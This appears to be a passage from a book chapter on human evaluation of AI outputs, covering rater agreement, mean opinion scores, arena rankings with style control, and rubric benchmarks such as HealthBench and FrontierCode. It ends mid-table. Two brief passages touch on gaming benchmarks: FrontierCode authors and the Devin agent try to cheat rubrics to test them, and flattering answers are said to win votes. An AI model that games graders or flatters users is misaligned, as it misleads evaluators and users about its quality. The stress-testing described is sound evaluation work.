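Zhang and Çöltekin tested whether programs could predict disagreement from the text alone, using three collections of comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. One comment criticised men who call their girlfriends sexist insults. Two of its five raters found it offensive, perhaps because it repeated the insults. The correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings was only about 0.3 to 0.45, and the programs often underestimated disagreement over the most divisive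 comments. Such a program might help the bank decide which replies to show to more people, but it could not replace their ratings.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raters may agree often only because they give nearly every item the same answer. Suppose two people read the same 100 replies from the assistant, each calls 90 of them helpful, and they agree on 82. If each had picked 90 replies at random, both would say "helpful" on about 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and "unhelpful" on about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would still agree on about 82%.

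Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. In this case κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If each rater had called half the replies helpful and they had still agreed on 82%, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and κ would be 0.64.

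The two raters with a kappa of zero each called about 90% of the replies helpful, but of the ten replies that one rater called unhelpful, the other called only one unhelpful. Their ratings would therefore be no use to a bank that wanted to find and fix its bad replies.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same reply, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings paired up regardless of which reply they belong to. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some raters skip replies, and the assessor can decide how much each disagreement counts. Assessors often use the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. Suppose two raters give one reply 5 and 4, and another 2 and 1. Dₒ is then 1. The six possible pairs of these four ratings have an average squared difference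 of 6.67, which is Dₑ, so alpha is 1 − 1/6.67, or 0.85. Cohen's kappa in its basic form would treat the raters as never agreeing. Using squared differences again assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced, but another version of alpha uses only their order.

Both statistics can look low when one answer is very common, because they then depend on a few cases. For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025), which used three trained raters for each text, also reported how often all three agreed, which was 81%. It is sensible to report both kinds of figure, along with the share of each answer. An assessor shouldn't compare the kappa of a sample full of difficult complaints with that of a sample of routine questions.

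Nobody has established how much agreement is enough. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where people agreed more, and 0.28 in the other seven. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a chatbot's conversations, and all five gave the same answer only about a quarter of the time. Most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, partly because they felt outsiders would not accept their data without it. Even so, several doubted that agreement showed the ratings were right.

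Averaging over more people gives a steadier result. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that the reliability of a single rater's preference ratings was poor, at 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. It estimated that moderate reliability would take three or four raters, and that good reliability would cost about nine times as much as a single rating. The formula for how a test's reliability rises as questions are added gives a similar answer when applied to raters. Starting from 0.24, four raters reach 0.56 and nine reach 0.74. But these figures describe the reliability of the average. With enough raters, the bank could establish precisely that a reply's average score is 3.0, even if no customer would give it a 3.

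### Telephone speech

Telephone engineers have standardized ratings like these. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for telephone networks, describes the procedures in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), also known as P.800. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) describes the most common kind of test, in which listeners score samples of speech from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average is the *mean opinion score*, or MOS.

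A mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.1 means little by itself. ITU (2016) set out a vocabulary that separates scores for listening, talking and holding a conversation, and scores people give from those a program calculates. In a companion document, ITU (2016) listed the minimum information that should accompany a score for readers to interpret it correctly. A network operator can therefore make a narrow claim about how its calls sound under stated conditions without first defining good sound.

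Listening tests are slow and expensive, so engineers developed programs to predict listeners' ratings. The best known was PESQ, which ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) made a standard. It was meant for the narrow range of frequencies that traditional telephone lines carry. Calls over the internet and 4G networks brought new kinds of processing, which stretch or compress the sound slightly in time, fill gaps left by missing data, and keep adjusting the volume. ITU concluded that PESQ could not give accurate and reliable results for such calls, and withdrew it in January 2024.

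ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* describes its successor, P.863, which covers a much wider range of frequencies and predicts the score that listeners would give in a P.800 test. Its scope is also limited, and ITU lists conditions where it should not be used, where users have complained of inaccurate predictions, and where it has not yet been validated. It measures only distortion and noise in one direction, so it could give a high score to a call with such a long delay that the speakers keep talking over each other. ITU states that P.863 cannot replace tests with people.

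Newer predictors are neural networks trained on recordings that listeners have already scored, and they have the same difficulty with unfamiliar material. *ProxyMOS* (2026) compared eight of them on natural speech that software had cleaned up and on synthetic Russian speech. One model's ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the listeners' ranking on the cleaned-up speech but 0.47 on the Russian speech, and no model was best on both. *WTMOS* (2026) tested predictors on 19 collections of recordings. The typical error was 0.42 points on telephone speech, but some collections recorded in messier conditions had many errors of more than two points, which is half the scale.

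The predictors can also miss things that listeners would notice. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) altered recordings in controlled ways and found that the predictors reliably detected damage to the signal but were insensitive to errors of rhythm and intonation that affect meaning. A synthetic voice that stresses the wrong words could therefore get a good predicted score. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends calling such figures "predicted MOS" because they aren't listeners' opinions.

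### Disagreement as error or as information

The mean opinion score averages people's ratings, which hides their disagreement. Averaging is reasonable for a noisy phone line, which nearly everyone dislikes, but more questionable for tone.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes two ways researchers handle disagreement between raters. Some try to resolve it, by taking a majority vote or discarding the cases where raters differ, while others keep every rater's answer and treat the spread as part of the result. Plank favours the second approach but accepts that raters also make mistakes, and uses the term *human label variation* only for differences that remain when people give their best judgement.

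Training and clearer instructions usually make raters agree more. Aroyo and Welty argue that this agreement can be misleading, and their best evidence is a set of official guidelines for marking relations in news text. The guidelines required raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Raters therefore had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital, even though the sentence described her coming somewhere else "to get away from the chaos" in the capital. Raters who followed the guidelines would all agree on an answer that is wrong on the most natural reading of the sentence.

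The point about guidelines does not depend on Aroyo and Welty's much broader claim that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative". That claim is hard to accept. If the bank's published rule allows seven days and a rater approves a reply that promises thirty, the rater has made a mistake, however many others do the same.

The right approach depends on what the bank has claimed. If it claims only that its replies are polite, plain and calm, raters have a standard, and the assessor should train them to apply it consistently, much as food companies train tasting panels. A rater who marks a calm reply down for lacking warmth has misunderstood the task. But if the bank claims that customers find the tone right, the study is meant to measure that rater's dislike, and training would remove it.

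The choice of raters can also change the verdict. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recruited raters across age groups, genders and ethnic groups, and asked each of them 16 questions about every conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

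The researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, which left 36,400 overall judgements. Just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An expert in online safety had also labelled each conversation, and a panel of other experts had checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

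The experts may have spotted dangers that lay people missed, or they may have applied company rules that most of the public would find too strict. The figures are consistent with either explanation, but they show that a developer could improve its safety record considerably by choosing a different panel, without changing the chatbot. An assurer should therefore find out who the raters were before looking at the score.

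Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences from carelessness. Some of their checks could confuse the two. For example, they treated giving every conversation the same label as a sign of poor work, but a person with a very high tolerance for rude chatbots might honestly do that.

Later research suggests that sincere differences are common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI replies. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

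### Telling error from real difference

Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of trouble, any of which could lead one rater to give a reply a 5 and another to give it a 1. A tired rater may have misread the reply. The instructions may not have explained whether to judge the tone or the decision. The extract may have left out the message in which the customer mentioned a death. The raters may like different things. One rater may have been unsuitable, such as a crowdworker who had a chatbot fill in the answers. Firing the raters would not fix the instructions or the extract, but Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers did something similar, rejecting large amounts of work and refusing to pay for it.

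Asking the same people again is a simple way to check whether their disagreement is real. If the customer who gave 1 gives 1 again a few weeks later, and the one who gave 5 gives 5, they probably do see the reply differently. If their answers change, much of the disagreement was noise. Researchers rarely do this check. Harvey and colleagues report a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research had measured whether people repeat their answers. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before asking again. People may remember their answers after a day, and may have changed their minds after a year.

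In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They were fairly consistent when they had first found one reply much better, but their slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers left them out of later tests. Ten people is a small group, though the result is unsurprising.

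*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more thorough test. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or left it open. They could choose more than one answer and had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 answers and its reason made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

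The raters upheld 89% of their own answers, but 38% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that none of the raters who chose it still supported. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed the answers that raters had rejected as their own mistakes. Mistakes therefore accounted for part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. All the sentence pairs came from a collection that people had already disagreed about, so the proportions would probably differ for ordinary material.

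Even a rater's own second thoughts are an imperfect test of whether their first answer was a mistake. One text said that a newspaper's price for printed inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each, and raters had to decide whether the inserts could cost as much as $5. One rater first answered that the text ruled this out but later rejected that answer, presumably because a lowest price doesn't set a highest one. Two of the other three raters thought the rejected answer made sense. Raters also saw each other's reasons in the second round, so some may have been persuaded by a colleague rather than noticing a mistake themselves.

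*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to separate several causes of disagreement statistically. In its model, an answer depends on how hard the item is, the rater's lasting habits, how that rater interprets the item, and passing influences such as fatigue. The paper then looks at who accepted whose answers. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, raters are probably aiming at the same truth and finding some items hard. If certain pairs of raters regularly accept each other's answers, they may share an interpretation that others don't.

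The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for how readily each judge accepted answers, and 0.23 for particular pairs of raters. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that the raters had different but coherent ideas of the right answer. A mixture of causes seems more likely, because the variance for items was about four times that for pairs, and a judge who accepts fewer answers may just be strict. With only four raters, any estimate of how much people differ is very rough. Chew and colleagues also warn that two raters may keep agreeing because they share a bad shortcut.

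The main weakness of asking people twice is that some will make the same mistake both times, such as a customer who thinks 1 is the top of the scale. The bank could catch this by asking for a one-line reason with each rating, which would distinguish a customer who gives 1 because the reply "sounds as if they don't care" from one who gives 1 and writes "very kind". After correcting such mistakes, the bank could report the distribution of ratings instead of a single verdict, as *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues it should be done. It might report that 70% of customers found its replies to bereaved people suitable and 20% found them cold, along with whether the same customers gave the same answers a month later.

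## Preference rankings built from pairwise choices

Some customers score more strictly than others. One may give two replies a 3 and a 2, while another gives them a 5 and a 4, even though both think the first reply is better. If the bank only wants to choose between two assistants, it can show customers a reply from each and ask which they prefer. This is a *pairwise comparison*. Some schools have marked essays this way, and a public website uses it to rank hundreds of language models.

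### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the *law of comparative judgement*, which turns choices like these into measurements. Thurstone assumed that how good a thing seems to someone varies from moment to moment around an average, and that people pick whichever of two things seems better at the time. If the averages are far apart, nearly every choice goes the same way. If they are close, the choices split almost evenly. We can therefore work backwards from the split to the distance between the averages. The simplest version is:

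P(i beats j) = Φ((mᵢ − mⱼ) / s)

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the average impressions, s is how much the difference between the two impressions varies, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, which is easier to calculate:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, each b is the strength of one competitor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares ranking language models this way to ranking sports teams, with each language model as a player and each human preference as the result of a match.

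Suppose customers prefer assistant A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B to C in 75 of 100 (3 to 1). This model multiplies those odds to predict that customers will prefer A to C at 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C.

Rankings usually give the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Multiplying each b by about 174 gives a rating R, and the formula becomes:

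P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated system, and a 70-point lead means winning about 60% of comparisons. A rating of 1,500 has no meaning by itself, because the predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

### How the chatbot arena works

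The best-known ranking of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

A visitor types a question, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the voter can't simply favour a famous one.

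Arena filters votes before ranking models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on how often the same popular question can count, which removes around 10% of votes. Two other filters remove users with statistically odd voting patterns and conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity. Arena then finds the Bradley-Terry strengths that make the remaining votes most probable, giving less weight to battles involving models that appear much more often than others.

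Each score has a confidence interval, which reflects how much the score might have differed with another set of votes. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a *rank spread*, the best and worst ranks a model could plausibly hold.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 points ahead of another Google model, which means it would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons between the two. Against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, it would be expected to win only about 55%. Arena also publishes a table with error margins, where the top model has 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, after 4,273 votes, and a rank spread from first to third. A company that advertises "ranked first" on such evidence is claiming more than the votes support.

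Arena also makes money from the companies it ranks. Its paid evaluation service sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on users' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Auditors also take money from the companies they audit, but they work under professional rules on independence.

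### Drifting standards and steady comparisons

The "both are bad" button makes it possible to compare two kinds of judgement by the same people. Voters can choose one answer just by comparing it with the other, but rejecting both requires some standard of what is good enough.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, from a base of roughly one vote in six. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about two in three.

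Neither harder questions nor a new crowd of voters explains the rise well. It was nearly as large after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the questions' language, subject and difficulty, and it also appeared when they followed individual voters, tracked by network address. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised everyone's expectations.

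The comparisons were less steady in the early months of the data, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. Slight preferences can also change within days, as they did in the retest of ten people described earlier. But the 2024 figures are good evidence that a comparison can stay the same while people's standards change.

A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. By August 2024, a typical model in the arena would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, 20.6% of the time compared with 19.4%. Customers may likewise prefer the bank's new assistant to its old one and still find both cold.

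Chen and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which they estimated each month's drift from pairs that did not involve a given model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on that model. On average, this cut the upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An assessor could do something similar by including the same set of old replies in every survey. If customers start rating those replies lower too, their standards have probably changed.

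### Length and formatting

People may prefer an answer because it is long or looks well organised. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare answers with various deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

In August 2024 the arena's operators, a research group called LMSYS, introduced *style control* to separate this effect from the rest of a model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

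P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each g is how strongly that feature affects votes. Fitting the model estimates the g's and the models' strengths together. The four features in the first version were length, headings, bold text and lists.

For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so the same difference counts for more when the total is small. A 20-word difference gives 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 words, and 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the results so that the four features could be compared.

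Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, one with an advantage of one rescaled unit in length would win about 56% of votes, while one with the same advantage in lists would win about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so this higher coefficient included some of the effect of length.

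The correction moved several well-known models a long way, both in the overall ranking and in a separate ranking for hard questions:

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard questions, before | Hard questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

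Three models started in sixth place because models could share a rank. The high ranks of GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had surprised people, since both were small, cheap models. Style control revealed the true order only if style was separate from quality.

### When style is part of the quality

Suppose two assistants explain how to cancel a stolen card. They give the same facts, but one uses five numbered steps and the other a solid paragraph. Customers prefer the steps 60% of the time because they are easier to follow with a phone in one hand, which gives that assistant a 70-point lead. If style control attributed the whole lead to the list format, the two assistants would be rated equal, and the ranking would omit a real difference in helpfulness.

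Length raises the same problem. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that length may correlate with real quality. For example, explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and more accurate. The formula shows only that longer answers win more often, not whether voters were impressed by padding or by an explanation they needed.

The method also estimates a single effect for each feature across all kinds of conversation, even though a numbered list that suits a recipe would be out of place in a letter of condolence. When Arena launched its ranking for web search in August 2025, it noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula while it studied the issue.

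Other corrections are much easier to defend. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new type of battle, which interrupts an ordinary chat, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. It added a term to remove this bias. The correction loses nothing of value, because an answer's position has no effect on how helpful it is.

At the other extreme, Arena has extended style control to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. This may be sensible for someone who wants to know which model explains tax law best. But the bank's claim is about tone, so these controls would remove part of what customers were asked to judge. As with communication in Messick's mathematics test, someone first has to decide whether emoji and positivity are part of the quality being measured.

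An experiment could show how much formatting sways votes. The assessor would format one answer in two ways and randomly assign which version competes. To find out whether voters were right to be swayed, the assessor would also have to check whether people understood the version they preferred better or made fewer mistakes when following it. Without such evidence, it is best to report the ranking both with and without style control. Arena still publishes a version without it.

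### Private tests and chosen scores

The formula also assumes that the published scores are a fair sample of all the scores models received. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that they were not. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published the result for only one. Meta had tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

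Picking the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical versions, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

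"The Leaderboard Illusion" also objected to how the arena distributed its data, which developers can use to learn what the arena's visitors ask. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

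LMArena was right that the size of the effect was uncertain. Singh and colleagues' larger estimates came from a simulation and depended on how much they assumed the versions varied. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But the overlapping margins of error don't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the best score takes advantage of the chance variation those margins describe.

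New votes correct for luck, but not for choosing the version that arena voters happen to like. LMArena said that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which is true only if "better" means more pleasing to those voters. In the case of Llama 4, for example, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

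Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and only the developer receives the results. Singh and colleagues had called for publishing every score and setting a fixed limit on the number of versions tested at a time, such as three. An assurer relying on a leaderboard score should therefore ask the developer how many versions it tested.

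### Preferences that run in a circle

More votes can reduce chance error, and better rules can stop developers from choosing among scores, but neither helps if people's preferences don't fit on a single scale.

Suppose a bank is choosing between assistants A, B and C, and its customers fall into three equal groups:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second group prefers B to C and C to A.
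- The third group prefers C to A and A to B.

Even when every customer has a consistent order of preference, customers as a whole can prefer A to B by two to one, B to C by two to one, and C to A by two to one.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce these results, because if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. From the first two results alone, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but A wins only 33%. If each pair meets equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every comparison. A million more votes would only narrow the error margins around these equal scores.

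The scores also depend on how many people from each group vote. If the first group sends twice as many voters as each of the others, A comes top, followed by B and then C. If the second group does so instead, B comes top, even though no customer has changed their mind and no assistant has improved.

An assessor can detect circular preferences by comparing the results for each pair with the ranking model's predictions, and can then report results separately for each pair or each group of raters. Arena publishes separate rankings for subjects such as law and medicine, but these would not separate people who want different things from an answer to the same question.

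### What a vote records

Arena's voters are volunteers who choose the questions, and some vote far more than others. In the data that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on the text leaderboard in November 2026, though it topped the benchmark that O'Shei reported on. These results are compatible because the text leaderboard is meant to show which model is best at everyday chat.

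Users also vote early, so a vote, like a thumbs-up, can reward an answer about a rash or a tax form before the user finds out that the advice was wrong. Flattering answers can win votes for the same reason.

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The ranking goes beyond votes by recording whether users download the finished file, express disapproval, or have to ask again. These signals come later than a first impression, but a user may well download a spreadsheet before noticing that the totals are wrong.

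## Rubrics that split a judgement into written criteria

A vote in an arena records which answer someone preferred, but not why. If customers prefer the bank's old assistant to its new one, the bank still doesn't know whether to fix the facts, the layout or the tone. A *rubric* sets out the reasons in advance as a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which someone marks an output. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and AI developers now use rubrics for work that exact answers and functional tests cannot fully assess, such as medical advice, research reports and the readability of code.

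### Writing the criteria and adding up the marks

Suppose the bank wants a rubric for replies to customers who ask whether they can get a fee refunded. It first asks people who know the work what a good reply contains. The complaints team says the reply must give the correct rule and the deadline for claiming. The marketing team wants a greeting, a link to the claim form and an offer of further help. Showing both teams some real replies also helps, because people often can't name a requirement until they see a reply that breaks it.

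The bank then has to word the criteria specifically. Markers need much less judgement to apply "States that the customer can claim within 30 days of the charge" than "The reply is accurate". Each criterion should also cover only one thing. If a criterion is "Gives the rule and the deadline", markers won't know how to mark a reply that gives only the rule.

Next come the weights. The bank gives 5 marks for the correct rule, 2 for the deadline, and 1 each for the greeting, the link and the offer of help. The usual way to combine them is:

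Score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a weight, and each m is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The bank's weights add up to 10, so it can mark replies out of 10.

Adding up marks lets strengths make up for faults. A reply that states the wrong rule can still score 5 out of 10 by getting everything else right. If the bank finds this unacceptable, it can make the correct rule a *hard requirement*, so that any reply without it scores zero. It can also subtract marks for things a reply should never do, such as asking for a customer's PIN.

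Suppose a customer asks about a fee from last week. One assistant replies, "Yes, you can claim this fee back, as long as you do it by 30 June." This is what the customer needed, but it has no greeting, link or offer of help, so it scores 7. Another assistant opens with a greeting, explains the rules for three kinds of fee in one long paragraph, and ends with the link and an offer of help. The correct rule and deadline are in the paragraph, so this reply scores 10, even though the customer can't tell which of the three rules applies.

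No marker has made a mistake here, and making the correct rule a hard requirement would not help, because both replies state it. The bank could add a criterion worth 4 marks, "Makes clear which rule applies to this customer". The first reply would then score 11 out of 14 and the second 10. But markers would have to judge what is clear to a customer, which is the kind of judgement the rubric was meant to spell out. The bank would also have to see a confusing reply before it thought to add the criterion.

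### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, gives each conversation its own rubric because a single rubric can't cover every question people ask about their health. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, or about ten per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good reply would avoid. A language model marks each reply, and the reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

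Specific criteria let a physician ask for what matters in a particular case. For someone with crushing chest pain, that might be a clear instruction to call an ambulance, which would be a fault in a reply to someone with a mild cold. But even specific criteria leave room for judgement. When physicians checked whether replies met some of the criteria, they often disagreed. A criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" narrows the question, but physicians still have to decide what counts as clear.

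### Maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode

FrontierCode, the benchmark for whether maintainers would merge an AI-written change, applies the same approach to code. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in the results.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition built the first version of FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks. The company recruited more than 20 developers from the projects behind 36 open-source repositories. They spent over 40 hours on each task, wrote the criteria and decided what "mergeable" meant in their own project. Cognition kept the instructions to the AI short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because a human contributor would also have to work out much of what the maintainer wanted.

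A program can check many of the criteria:

| What the criterion concerns | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Runs tests. In complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording the AI chose |
| Whether the change builds cleanly and breaks nothing else | Runs commands that must finish without an error |
| Whether the AI's own tests detect the fault | Runs those tests on the original code, where they must fail |
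| Whether the change leaves unrelated code alone | Limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's help |
| Whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions | Asks a language model to compare the change with a written description |

The maintainer labels each criterion a *blocker* if failing it would stop a merge, and a non-blocker otherwise. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise gets its weighted share of the marks. Blockers can concern speed, scope or style as well as whether the code works.

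Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are subjective, and they describe several checks. Each task's author first pretends to be a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a bad solution. If this works, the rubric is too loose. Cognition also asks Devin to look for new ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check that better work scores higher. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random sample of the tasks themselves.

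These checks are much more thorough than writing criteria without checking them, but it is less clear how well they worked. The article says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it accepts fewer bad solutions. Elsewhere it gives 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, which include rejecting good solutions, compared with "other leading benchmarks". An assurer would need to know which of these claims the analysis supports.

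### A warning printed in two ways

One of Cognition's examples shows how a maintainer's preference becomes a criterion. In a task from a C++ project called jsonschema, the AI must create a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the code. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream.

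Both versions print the same text in the same place, but the maintainer had made the first method a blocking requirement, so the second version scores zero.

The maintainer has good reason for this preference. If someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file while the rest still goes to the screen. The task also asked for all warnings to use the function, which could fairly mean the whole of each message. The rubric captures a problem that matters to maintainers and that a functional test would miss if it checked only the printed output.

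The penalty is harder to justify. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix the lines within minutes, but FrontierCode gives the change the same score as one that doesn't work at all. The criterion also applies even if the reason for it no longer holds. If the project decided that warnings would always go to the error stream, the two versions would be about equally good, but one would still fail.

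The maintainers who wrote the criteria may also have made them stricter than the standards they apply when merging changes. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the official solution differs from the change the project accepted in 80% of its tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these differences are clear improvements. In one case, an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security flaw in the project's own code. But the high percentage suggests that some merged changes might not pass the criteria.

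Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that satisfies the criteria, but maintainers might also approve some changes that fail one. Cognition could test this by showing failed changes, without the rubric, to several maintainers of the same project and asking whether they would merge them.

### Scores on the second version

FrontierCode 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its official solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition also put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a good solution fixes both.

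| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
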